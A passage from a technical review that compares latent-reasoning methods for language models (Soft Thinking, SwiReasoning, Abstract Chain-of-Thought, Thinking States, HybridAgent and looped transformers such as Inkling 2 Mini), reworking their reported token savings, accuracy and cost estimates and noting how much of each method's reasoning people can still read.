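Zhang and colleagues argue that a blend lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Wu and colleagues tested this on nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning by giving the model the blend, then only the blend's most likely word, then only its second most likely word. The model's next prediction was almost the same for the blend as for the top word alone, but usually very different for the second word. Even in blends built to be 60% one word and 40% another, the weaker word faded after the first two or three layers, where traces of both had appeared.

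Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same with a different measure. Replacing a blend with its top word left QwQ-32B's internal states almost unchanged, with an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Most blends consisted almost entirely of one word. Their average entropy was 0.18, roughly what two words with probabilities of 96% and 4% would give. When the probabilities were more evenly spread, the candidates were often prepositions or punctuation marks.

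Reasoning becomes repetitive when the model always follows the most likely word, and Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by adding random noise to the probabilities before blending. Reinforcement learning also needs randomness because it compares varied attempts, and *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that plain Soft Thinking always produces the same blend from the same context. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with noisy blends, but warns that reasoning may still degrade or repeat when a blend is unlike the model's usual inputs. None of these methods reduces the computation needed for each step.

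### Switching between text and blends

SwiReasoning, from Shi and colleagues, uses blends only when the model is unsure. It starts with blends and records the entropy at the first step. As soon as entropy falls below that level, it switches to ordinary text and records a new reference level. If entropy later rises above the new level, it returns to blends, but only after at least 512 steps of text. Since a blended phase can end after one step, most of the chain is probably still text.

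Unlimited switching raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 78.9% to 80.9% but used 5% more tokens than written chains. The savings come from capping the number of switches. Once the model has used half the allowed switches, the software inserts the end marker at each switch to text, which encourages the model to answer. If the model exceeds the cap, the software inserts "The final answer is" and permits only a short reply.

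On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with the cap reached 90% accuracy 1.36 times as fast as with written chains, and 80% accuracy 2.17 times as fast. Both accuracies are well below the 96% it reached with unrestricted written chains. Closer to that level, SwiReasoning scored 95.8% with 4,266 tokens, about 10% fewer than the 4,729 a written chain used to score 95.6%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, there was no clear saving near full length.

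The largest reported gains come more from the forced answer than from the blends. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 92% with an average of 301 tokens, while written chains limited to 256 tokens scored 6%, apparently because they ran out of tokens before answering. Shi and colleagues separated the two effects in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B by keeping the cap and turning off the blends. This text-only version averaged 36.6% over five benchmarks with 936 tokens, and the full method averaged 39.9% with 907. The blends added about three points of accuracy and saved 3% of the tokens.

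### A vocabulary of invented symbols

*Thinking Without Words* (2026), by Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM, introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which replaces the written chain with a short string of new tokens. The method adds 64 symbols to the model's vocabulary, with names such as C, AE and BB, and allows at most 128 of them per chain. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the model has to learn a use for them.

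Training starts with a written chain for each question. A training example for the train question would contain the question, the written calculation, a string of symbols and the answer "16:25". The symbols can attend to the calculation, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols, so information from the calculation can reach the answer only through the symbols. The symbols are random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds.

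The next phase removes the written calculation. The model generates symbols from the question alone and trains on the question, those symbols and the correct answer. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning trains the model on the symbols and answers together, and another language model scores the replies from 0 to 10.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The written-chain version also received both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply. The token counts include the answer.

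| Benchmark | Score, written | Tokens, written | Score, symbols | Tokens, symbols | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 | 11.6× |
| GPQA | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 | 7.9× |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 | 4.3× |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 | 2.7× |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 | 2.2× |

The result on MATH-500 also held for a model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 94.6% with symbols and 95.0% with text, and it used 11 times fewer tokens with symbols.

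The AIME result is weak evidence about symbols. A chain can contain at most 128 of them, so at least 96% of those 3,438 tokens were ordinary text in the reply, where the model presumably did most of its working. The written chains were also unusually long after reinforcement learning. Before it, they averaged 4,627 tokens and scored 23.3%, about a point less than the model scored with symbols. The model used 26% fewer tokens with symbols than with those earlier chains.

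A more serious problem is that Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode to keep the comparison controlled. When Shi and colleagues left that mode on, Qwen3-8B scored 67.5% on AIME 2025 with about 12,900 tokens, compared with 24.4% when using the symbols. On MATH-500, it scored 96.0% with about 5,000 tokens. The symbols can apparently replace a short, simple chain of thought, but nobody has shown that they can replace the long chains that account for most of the inference cost.

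It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the symbols. Ramji and colleagues tried another method that gradually removes the written steps without replacing them. It scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, while the method with symbols scored 88.0% with 173 tokens before reinforcement learning. At that point, the symbols had no advantage in this model, although they did about two points better in two smaller ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the score with symbols to 90.8%, but the researchers didn't apply it to the method without symbols.

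By the end of training, the model seems to use the symbols. Shuffling their order lowered its MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting the string to 32 symbols lowered it to 84.6%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered strings were unlike those the model trained on.

Symbols have a practical advantage over continuous thoughts and blends because software can treat them as ordinary tokens. Each has a probability, which reinforcement learning requires. Serving software only has to restrict the model to the 64 symbols and the end marker during reasoning, while Soft Thinking required changes to the sampling, the input layer and the model code. Speculative decoding should also work if the draft model learns the symbols too. But each symbol still takes a full forward pass.

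### Thoughts formed while reading

The method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* moves the reasoning into prefill. It splits the question into chunks of about eight tokens. After the main model processes a chunk, a small single-layer component writes a short thought in words, or only an end marker if there is nothing to work out. Another small component compresses the thought into a fixed number of vectors, which the model adds to the next chunk at an early layer.

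In one test problem, Derrick makes 10 dozen doughnuts a day. After reading this, the model writes "10\*12=120". When it reads that he charges $2 each, it writes "120\*2=240", and when it reads that the question is about June, it multiplies by 30. By the end of the question, it has the answer, 7,200. The thoughts don't add positions to the main model's context, so they don't enlarge its KV cache.

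Each thought can affect the next, so the model can't process the whole question in a single parallel pass. The software first runs all the chunks at once, as if none needed a thought. It then keeps the results up to the first chunk that produced a thought, adds that thought to the next chunk and reruns the rest. With three thoughts, this takes four rounds and gives exactly the same result as going chunk by chunk.

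Training avoids even these repeated rounds because the correct thoughts exist in advance. For the mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the earliest point in each question at which the model could work out each step. The software can then add all the thoughts to the right chunks and process the whole example in one parallel pass. With ten thoughts, a training pass took about ten times as long for Coconut, which has to train serially, while the time for Thinking States stayed nearly constant.

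The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two-step questions require combining two facts. In one version, the facts appear in the training data, and in the other, the model had already learned them.

| Task | Written chain | Direct answer | Coconut | Thinking States | Speedup over written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 60.5% | 34.1% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 2.66× |
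| Two-step questions, facts in training data | 54.8% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 54.9% | 1.19× |
| Two-step questions, facts already known | 43.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 43.1% | 1.23× |

Thinking States therefore matched written chains only where it cut the time by 16% to 19%. A busy server might save less, because rerunning parts of the question takes extra arithmetic, which is usually the bottleneck during prefill.

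The method did better than written chains at tracking changes through a long text. After training on sequences of up to 40 coin flips, a model using it was right every time on sequences of 40 to 100, while a model that wrote out its reasoning was right 64% of the time.

Many of its errors on school mathematics arose because the model had to start reasoning before it knew the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors of 8 units, three-quarters of them occupied, and the question at the end is how many units are empty on each floor. The model had already calculated the number of empty units in the whole building and answered 30 instead of 2. Repeating the question at the start of the problems it had got wrong raised accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%. That probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers didn't change the problems it had got right and the score could only rise.

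A short question also limits how much the model can reason while reading. The train question would fill only three chunks, and any steps within the same chunk depend mostly on the small one-layer component. The method is a poor fit for a competition problem that takes a few lines to state and thousands of tokens to solve, unless it also works while the model is writing, which its developers leave to future research.

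### What each design saves and what people can read

| Design | Saving over written chains | Change in score | Added to the KV cache | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Thinking | 12% to 22% of tokens in the original tests, none in Shi and colleagues' | up 0.5 to 2.5 points, or down 1.5 | one entry per blend | the top word of each blend |
| SwiReasoning | about 10% of tokens near full accuracy on MATH-500 | almost none | one entry per step | the text, and the top word of each blend |
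| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 55% to 91% of tokens | down 1.8 to up 2.4 points | one entry per symbol | only the reply |
| Thinking States | 16% to 62% of the time | down 18 points to almost none | nothing | short thoughts in words |

Invented symbols save the most memory in absolute terms because they replace the longest text. With a cache the size of Llama 3 70B's, cutting 1,671 tokens to 144 would free about 500 megabytes per user. Thinking States avoids cache growth from reasoning altogether, but the written chains in its tests were short.

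Soft Thinking stays readable but saves little because models mostly follow the top word at each step. Listing those words gives ordinary sentences that are probably a fair record of the reasoning. If further training taught models to rely more on the other words, the list would leave out more of the reasoning.

People can record the exact string of invented symbols and count how often each one appears. Ramji and colleagues found that a few symbols became very common and most stayed rare, as with words in a natural language, but they didn't work out what any of the symbols mean. In Thinking States, people can read the same words that the software compresses and passes on. But the main model can still do some reasoning in its own layers and pass the results to later chunks through attention without writing them down.

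## Latent reasoning in agents that use tools

An agent can do part of its reasoning in vectors and still call tools in text. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) built small agents of this kind that took 35.5% to 54.7% fewer generation steps than matched text agents. They estimate that their agents cost 2.7 to 3.7 times less to run, but the step counts support a saving of only 1.6 to 2.2 times.

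### Switching between text and vectors

The system, HybridAgent, feeds hidden states back as inputs, as Coconut does. But it first passes each one through a small adapter called HybridLink:

next input = *h* + *W*₂ × *σ*(*W*₁ × *h*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices learned in training, and *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. Because *h* is part of the sum, the adapter only has to learn a correction that makes the hidden state more like the word vectors the model normally takes as input. Without the adapter, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4% instead of 88.2%.

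In text mode, the model works like any other language model until it generates a special marker that opens latent mode, where it stops choosing words. Each latent phase lasts between 16 and 256 steps. After each step, the software compares the adapter's output with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. If the nearest vector is that of the marker that ends latent mode, the model returns to text. It can then write a search query or a Python program, read the result and enter latent mode again.

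### Why the cache has to survive a tool call

If a server deletes an ordinary agent's KV cache between turns, it can rebuild the cache from the transcript. HybridAgent's transcript omits the latent steps, so the software keeps the whole cache while a tool runs, then adds the tool's output to it and continues. Zou and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as processing the entire sequence again, latent vectors included, because stored keys and values don't change as the sequence grows.

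This makes the method harder to offer commercially. A cache takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool, and providers normally keep caches for only minutes or hours. A provider could store the latent vectors instead and process them again along with the text, but it would have to build that into its service.

### How the agent learns

The researchers started with 54,000 written demonstrations of agents solving problems. Two OpenAI models labelled each reasoning step as routine or important, and the researchers measured how predictable each step was to the model they would train. They made predictable, routine steps latent and kept tool calls and key decisions in text.

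HybridLink then learned to turn the hidden state at each latent position into the vector of the next token in the original demonstration. Each latent step therefore starts out replacing one token, so this stage does not compress the reasoning, whereas Coconut and CODI compress many tokens into each thought.

The last stage of supervised training trains the model to read its own vectors. The model processes the original text in one parallel pass, and the adapter produces a vector for every latent position. In a second pass, these vectors replace the original words. Two passes are enough for a latent phase of any length, so this training avoids the long series of passes that Coconut needs. The training doesn't exactly match real use, because the vectors come from a pass over correct text rather than from earlier latent steps. Even so, this stage raised the 14B model's score on MATH-500 from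 73.8% to 84.2%, about the same as ordinary training on text (83.8%).

Latent steps have no token probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust, but HybridAgent doesn't need them. It makes random choices only in text, because with a fixed adapter each latent step follows automatically from what came before. The probability of a whole attempt is therefore

P(attempt) = product over text tokens of P(token | everything before it)

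where "everything" includes latent vectors and tool results. The software records the latent vectors from each attempt. When it updates the model, it feeds the same vectors back in, recomputes the probabilities of the text tokens, and raises or lowers them according to the reward. Because the recorded vectors stay fixed, this can teach the model when to enter latent mode and how to use what it finds there, but it doesn't directly train the model to produce better vectors.

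The reward depends on a correct answer and a valid layout, with a small bonus for using both search and Python. It doesn't favor latent mode or short attempts, but the share of latent steps still rose during training.

### Steps, speed and accuracy

Zou and colleagues trained HybridAgent from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and compared it with text agents built from the same models and training data. The 11 benchmarks covered mathematics, science, medicine, search and general agentic tasks. HybridAgent took 35.5% fewer steps at 4B, about 52% fewer at 8B and 54.7% fewer at 14B, counting both text and latent steps. It ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the text agents, a slightly larger gain than expected from the step counts alone.

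The table compares accuracy with that of text agents trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing and other tools, WebWalker requires searching through the pages of a website, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions.

| Benchmark | Text, 8B | HybridAgent, 8B | Text, 14B | HybridAgent, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
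| MATH-500 | 82.0% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2026 | 39.4% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| GPQA | 43.9% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| GAIA | 32.0% | 43.7% | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| WebWalker | 30.0% | 42.5% | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |

The gains in mathematics are mostly within the margin of error, which averaged ±3.8 points. The gains on agentic tasks are much larger, although a stronger training method for text agents narrowed the gap for 8B models on GAIA from 11.7 points to 4.9.

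The savings also seem to come mainly from tasks that involve searching. On 560 mathematics problems, the 8B text agent wrote 596 tokens per problem, while HybridAgent wrote 302 and took 170 latent steps, a 21% reduction in total steps. At 14B, the text agent wrote 497 tokens, while HybridAgent wrote 284 and took 183 latent steps, a reduction of only 6%. Counting only the visible text would give reductions of 49% and 43%.

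### What happens when the vectors change

HybridAgent's vectors clearly affect its answers, unlike the thoughts in several of the earlier experiments. The researchers changed the vectors in various ways and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

| Change to latent mode | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Each vector replaced by the nearest word vector | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Latent mode blocked | 80.4% | 78.8% |
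| Vectors shuffled within each latent phase | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Each latent phase cut to one step | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Each vector replaced by the average vector | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Vectors taken from a different problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Each vector replaced by a random word | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Replacing the model's own thoughts with an average vector lowered the score by about 30 points here, although the average vector worked just as well in the chess experiment. The thoughts here therefore contain information about the problem that the model uses.

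But wrong vectors lowered accuracy far more than having none. Vectors from another problem can mislead the model, so the largest drops don't measure how much latent mode contributes. Blocking latent mode is a better test. It lowered accuracy by 4.2 points at 8B and 9.4 at 14B. Even this may overstate the contribution, because the model had learned to do much of its reasoning in latent mode and had no chance to adapt. The text agents, which were trained to reason entirely in text, came within 2.6 points of HybridAgent at 8B and 0.8 at 14B.

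Replacing each of HybridAgent's latent vectors with the nearest word vector lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so ordinary words captured most of what the model needed. The adapter also learned one token at a time. The latent mode therefore seems closer to writing words without displaying them than to packing several words into each step. If so, most of the saving comes from reasoning for fewer steps, which a text agent might also learn to do.

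### Reworking the cost estimate

Zou and colleagues estimate cost from the number of arithmetic operations. They count every text or latent step as a full forward pass, price an H100 at $2.50 per hour, and assume the chip reaches 10% of its peak arithmetic speed. They leave out the cost of running tools, prefill, and the part of attention that grows with context.

On these assumptions, cost should fall almost in proportion to the number of steps. Cutting steps by 35.5% would make an agent 1.6 times cheaper, and cutting them by 54.7% would make it 2.2 times cheaper. The published savings are larger, at 3.7 times for the 4B model, 3.6 times for the 8B model and 2.7 times for the 14B model. They are also in the reverse order to the cuts in steps, since the 4B model cut the fewest steps but supposedly saved the most money.

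The estimate gives operations per question but not the number of steps. We can approximate the number of steps by assuming two operations per parameter for each step. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, lists 4.0 billion parameters for the 4B version, which gives 8 billion operations per step, so the text agent's 51.2 trillion operations correspond to about 6,400 steps. Qwen lists 8.2 billion parameters for the 8B version, but only about 7.6 billion are used in arithmetic, because looking up an input token requires none. For the largest model, we use a round 14 billion parameters.

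In each cell below, the first number is for the text agent and the second for HybridAgent. Costs are per million questions.

| Model | Reported steps | Steps implied by the cost estimate | Published cost | Cost from reported steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,900 → 1,200 | 6,400 → 1,700 | $359 → $98 (3.7×) | $107 → $69 (1.6×) |
| 8B | 2,300 → 1,100 | 4,100 → 1,100 | $439 → $121 (3.6×) | $245 → $117 (2.1×) |
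| 14B | 2,200 → 1,000 | 2,400 → 900 | $470 → $176 (2.7×) | $433 → $196 (2.2×) |

Most of the discrepancy is in the text agents' baseline. At 8B, the two sources agree on HybridAgent's steps, but the cost estimate implies almost twice as many steps for the text agent. At 4B, it implies more than three times as many. At 14B, the two sources are fairly close.

Zou and colleagues don't explain the gap. They say that the cost estimate averages over evaluations with the same questions and limits, so it may cover a different mix of tasks from the step counts. The 4B baseline is especially puzzling because its implied average is 6,400 steps, but the paper reports that model's accuracy only on mathematics and science questions, for which the limit was 4,096. The estimate must include other tasks, apply the limit differently or count something besides generation steps.

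Even the lower savings are somewhat too high. To decide when to leave latent mode, the software has to compare each vector with the whole vocabulary, which takes about as much arithmetic as scoring every possible next word. The estimate counts the adapter's arithmetic in latent steps but apparently not this comparison, which would add roughly 8% to a latent step for an 8B model.

Omitting prefill matters more for an agent, because it also has to read tool results. In training, a search could return ten excerpts of 1,000 characters each, or about 2,500 tokens, which is more than either agent writes on an average question. Latent reasoning doesn't reduce that input. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) addresses it separately, using a small language model to condense each tool result into a fixed number of vectors for the main agent. The small model still has to read the full result, but it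 needs less computation per token than the main agent.

### Short chains, small models and custom software

An average of about 2,000 steps is short by current standards, since GPT-6 Astra writes about 52,000 output tokens on an average benchmark task. The HybridAgent models also perform well below what models of their size can achieve with long written reasoning. The 8B version scored 39.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.5% for the standard Qwen3-8B, whose written chains were about three times HybridAgent's 4,096-step limit. HybridAgent's results therefore don't show whether latent steps can replace the long chains that make reasoning expensive.

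Standard serving software doesn't support the method either. Zou and colleagues had to extend vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and verl, a reinforcement learning program, to handle latent steps and keep caches between turns. Their cost estimate assumes that hybrid and text agents use the chips equally well. If a hybrid service reached only half the utilization of a text service, the 2.2-fold saving at 14B would shrink to about 10%.

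### Would a briefer text agent save as much?

Zou and colleagues didn't compare HybridAgent with a text agent trained to be brief. A text agent that halved the length of its chains of thought would need about as many steps as HybridAgent at 8B and 14B, and fewer at 4B.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project, did make this comparison. It trained agents to choose at each turn between four continuous thoughts (latent mode) and a written chain of thought. The model learned latent mode by reproducing the actions of a successful text agent, without any training target for the thoughts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct attempts more when more of their turns were latent, and penalized latent turns in failed attempts.

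How many tokens latent reasoning saved depended on how wordy the original agent was. On a test of whether models call tools correctly, Qwen3-4B averaged 760 tokens and 86.1% accuracy. Three methods of shortening its written reasoning reduced this to 156–251 tokens, with accuracy of 85.1–88.4%. The latent method used 117 tokens and scored 89.2%. That was 85% fewer tokens than the original agent used, but only 25% fewer than the shortest written reasoning.

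On search questions, the seven-billion-parameter text agent already used only 236 tokens. Shortening its text saved at most 10%, while the latent method saved 44% and lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 41.7%. This is better evidence that latent reasoning can save more than shortening the text can, although the chains were far too short for the savings to matter much for cost.

The agents wrote out their reasoning mostly at the start of a task. On HotpotQA, 56% of first turns used latent reasoning, compared with 92% of third turns. One continuous thought per turn worked nearly as well as four, scoring 87.4% on the tool test compared with 89.2%. Jung and colleagues don't report results for a version without both continuous thoughts and written reasoning, so some of the latent turns may have needed no reasoning.

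*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains agents to act without new reasoning on turns where their earlier reasoning is enough. To find these turns, the method removes the reasoning from a turn in a recorded task and measures how much less likely the correct later actions become. If the likelihood barely changes, the agent learns to skip that reasoning. The remaining reasoning is ordinary text, so standard serving software can run the agent.

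### Later work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of HybridAgent. The closest later work, *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026), also mixes words and hidden states but doesn't use tools. Its method, VITAL, keeps roughly the most important fifth of the tokens in each reasoning step and replaces each run of other tokens with a single latent step. This compresses the text, which HybridAgent's supervised training doesn't do.

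A small added network decides at each position whether to write a word or continue in latent mode. Because that decision has a probability, reinforcement learning can adjust it directly, and the reward is higher for shorter correct attempts. VITAL raised average accuracy by a relative 9.6% in GPT-2 and 5.1% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with earlier fully latent methods at similar lengths. The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.7 billion parameters, so it is even further in size from a leading agent than HybridAgent is.

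## Looped models, which compute more for each token

Because a looped model does more computation for each token, looping reduces the total computation for reasoning only if the model writes much less. Published results don't show this happening in a large model. The most informative case is Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026. It costs a sixth as much per benchmark task as an ordinary model with the same score, but it writes 38% more text. Its computation is low because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which is unrelated to looping.

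### What repeating the layers costs

As with Huginn, the layer count of any looped model is the number of repeated layers times the number of passes, plus the number of layers that run once (*LoopCD*, 2026).

| Model | Layers stored | Layers that repeat | Passes | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
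| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |

Looping saves storage for the weights. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared ordinary models with looped ones that do about the same amount of computation per token. Looped models that made two passes had about 61% as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same width. The figure was 41% with four passes and 31% with eight.

Looping doesn't save arithmetic. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* compares Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, with an ordinary model with 44 separate layers. The two do similar amounts of computation per token and need the same amount of KV cache, because each looped layer receives different inputs on the second pass and so produces new keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between both passes, which halved its size but made the model perform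 worse, and they released the version with separate caches. A third pass improved the model slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

Loops also slow down generation. Each pass needs the result of the previous one, so if the whole stack repeats, the time per token grows in proportion to the number of passes, as *LoopCoder-v2* points out. Reusing the weights saves little time, because the layers of a large language model are too big for the small, fast memory inside a chip, so the chip generally has to fetch them from its main memory again on every pass.

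Looped models can save compute by repeating layers only where it helps. The Universal Transformer (2018) computes a halting probability for each position after every pass, adds these up, and stops updating the position when the sum crosses a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a small router to send some tokens through the repeated layers once and others two or three times. At equal training compute, Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested, but caught up and often did better at larger sizes. Such savings are easy to lose in practice. Ouro has a learned gate that chooses which pass supplies the output, but Raschka found that the released software runs all four passes before it applies the gate.

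### What Huginn and Ouro showed

Huginn, from February 2025, showed that a language model can learn to use a variable number of loops. During training, it ran a random number of loops, from one to 64, with low numbers more common. Its results improved with more loops, even though it had no special training in reasoning. On mathematics tests, it beat several open models with twice as many parameters, according to The Decoder's *Huginn*. But its absolute scores were modest, and nobody has shown that its loops can replace a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

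ByteDance's Ouro followed in October 2025. Its models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on a range of benchmarks. This greatly reduces the weights that must be stored but not the computation, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10 billion once. The reasoning version, Ouro-Thinking, still writes out a chain of thought. Ouro is therefore evidence that loops can replace extra layers, but only weak evidence that they can replace written steps.

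ByteDance found in controlled experiments that Ouro's advantage came from using knowledge better, not from being able to store more of it. A German team found a similar pattern in a much smaller 12-layer model with about 200 million parameters. According to The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, letting each layer repeat up to three times raised the model's mathematics score by 22%. The looped model also scored 6.4% higher than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same computation. The loops barely helped on questions about everyday situations.

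The 36-layer comparison is the most favorable evidence that loops can save computation, because the looped model performs better with the same amount of computation. But a model of that size can't do the kind of reasoning that accounts for most of the inference cost, so the result may not apply to that reasoning.

In theory, loops could replace a lot of text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which a looped model carries out *L* steps of a calculation internally and then writes one token to record its progress. If *L* were 10, a chain of 30,000 steps would need only 3,000 tokens. This is difficult to learn because ordinary training scores a model on the next written token, so nothing checks the nine steps in between. The more steps the model does without writing them down, the less guidance it gets.

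A developer also can't add loops to a finished model and expect it to reason better. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes an attempt with two Qwen3.8 models. The team ran a few of the middle layers two or three times and moved the hidden state only part of the way on each pass, so as not to confuse the later layers:

new state = old state + (1 ÷ *K*) × (output of the layers − old state)

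Here *K* is the number of passes. An earlier study reported a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test for a model with four billion parameters and at most 1.1 points for one with 30 billion. Digisensus found no gain beyond chance in its larger models, and some settings made the 27-billion-parameter model worse. The test required answers without written reasoning, so it fairly tested whether loops could replace text, although knowledge questions may be a poor way to detect a benefit. Nanbeige's developers did train their converted model, but still found that training a looped model from scratch worked better.

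### Inkling 2 Mini

Inkling 2 Mini was built for programming and long tasks that use tools. Its 24 layers form four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once per token, and the two middle blocks run three times. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the model's size as 26.4 billion parameters. Because the model is a mixture of experts, only 3.4 billion parameters are active for each token, or 5.4 billion counting the repeated layers each time they run. Thinking Machines shrank the model by keeping only the 128 most-used of the original 384 experts in each layer, according to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*.

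The loops double the number of layers run per token, from 24 to 48, but increase the parameters used, counting repeats, by only 59%. Two extra passes through 12 layers add 2 billion parameters' worth of work, so one pass takes about 1 billion. If the other 12 layers are similar, all 24 take about 2 billion, and the remaining 1.4 billion active parameters are outside the layers, presumably in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, which the loops don't repeat.

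Looping saves a lot of storage. The weights take up about 20 gigabytes, and the model runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. On the same assumptions, a version with 48 separate layers would have about 51 billion parameters and take up about 39 gigabytes, which wouldn't fit. This is a good reason to use loops for somebody who wants to run a model on a laptop. The saving matters less to a large provider, which can spread the weights over many chips and share them among many users.

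### The comparison with Qwen3.8 27B

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on its Intelligence Index and placed it on the frontier for intelligence relative to active parameters. The model generated about 152,000 output tokens and cost $0.59 per task. Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba with the same score, generated about 110,000 output tokens and cost $3.53 per task.

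This doesn't prove that looping cuts the computation needed for reasoning to a sixth. The table separates the factors that determine how much computation each model used to write its output, counting two operations per parameter for each token.

| | Qwen3.8 27B | Inkling 2 Mini | Effect on Inkling 2 Mini's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, before loops | 27 billion | 3.4 billion | 7.9 times less |
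| Added by loops | none | 2 billion | 1.6 times more |
| Output tokens per task | 110,000 | 152,000 | 1.4 times more |
| **Operations per task** | 5.9 quadrillion | 1.6 quadrillion | 3.6 times less |

Inkling 2 Mini used 3.6 times less computation than Qwen3.8 27B only because it has fewer active parameters. Its loops and its longer output both added to the computation. If it had written the same text without loops, it would have used 5.7 times less.

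But it would probably have scored lower without loops. We can't tell how much lower from this comparison, because the two models also differ in training data, training methods and developer. To isolate the effect of the loops, Thinking Machines would have to train an otherwise identical model without them and give it as many tokens as it needed to reach the same score.

The reported advantage in computation is 2.8-fold, less than the 3.6-fold in the table. Attention, which the table leaves out, may account for the difference. According to Digisensus, 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8 27B keep a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back over the whole text, so at most 16 use ordinary attention. Inkling 2 Mini runs 48 layers for each token. If many of those use ordinary attention, its computation would grow faster than Qwen's as texts get longer. The ratio would fall to 2.8 if attention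 added about 29% to Inkling 2 Mini's computation and nothing to Qwen's.

Neither ratio fully explains the sixfold difference in cost. The bills also include input, which can be most of the cost for an agent, and depend on what the companies hosting each model charge.

The token counts are also evidence that loops don't automatically make a model concise. Inkling 2 Mini wrote almost three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, which averaged about 52,000 on version 5.0 of the index. A small model may need more attempts and corrections than a large one, whatever its architecture.

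Costs can be much lower on narrower tests. BDH-CQ, a 2026 model, solved 29.5% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 for $0.0007 per task. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of small colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The cost of solving these puzzles is no guide to the cost of writing software or preparing a report.

### From one loop to three

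Thinking Machines ran a better-controlled test on a research version of the model with an adjustable number of passes. The test measured the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that going from one pass to three raised the horizon from 16 to 37 seconds.

That is a large relative gain. It corresponds to about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 373 days, the trend Ward and colleagues found across models. But the absolute gain is small. GPT-5.5's horizons of about three minutes and 1,500 tokens work out to roughly eight reasoning tokens per second of human work, so the extra 21 seconds would equal about 175 tokens. Both conversions are rough, since Thinking Machines may have used different questions.

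On a test that required a sequence of logical operations, performance kept improving up to ten passes, although training had used at most five. Loops should help most on this kind of task, because each operation depends on the one before.

When the model could write out its reasoning, more passes made the chains shorter, and Thinking Machines judged that they remained readable. The experiment supports the claim that loops can replace some written reasoning steps, at least in a model of this size.

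### Does the shorter chain repay the loops?

The article gives no chain lengths, so we can't calculate the saving directly, but we can calculate how much shorter the chains would have to be to break even. Assuming the research version has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, going from one pass to three multiplies the parameters used per token by 1.59. If arithmetic or reading the weights dominates the cost, the chain has to shrink to 1 ÷ 1.59, or 63%, of its original length.

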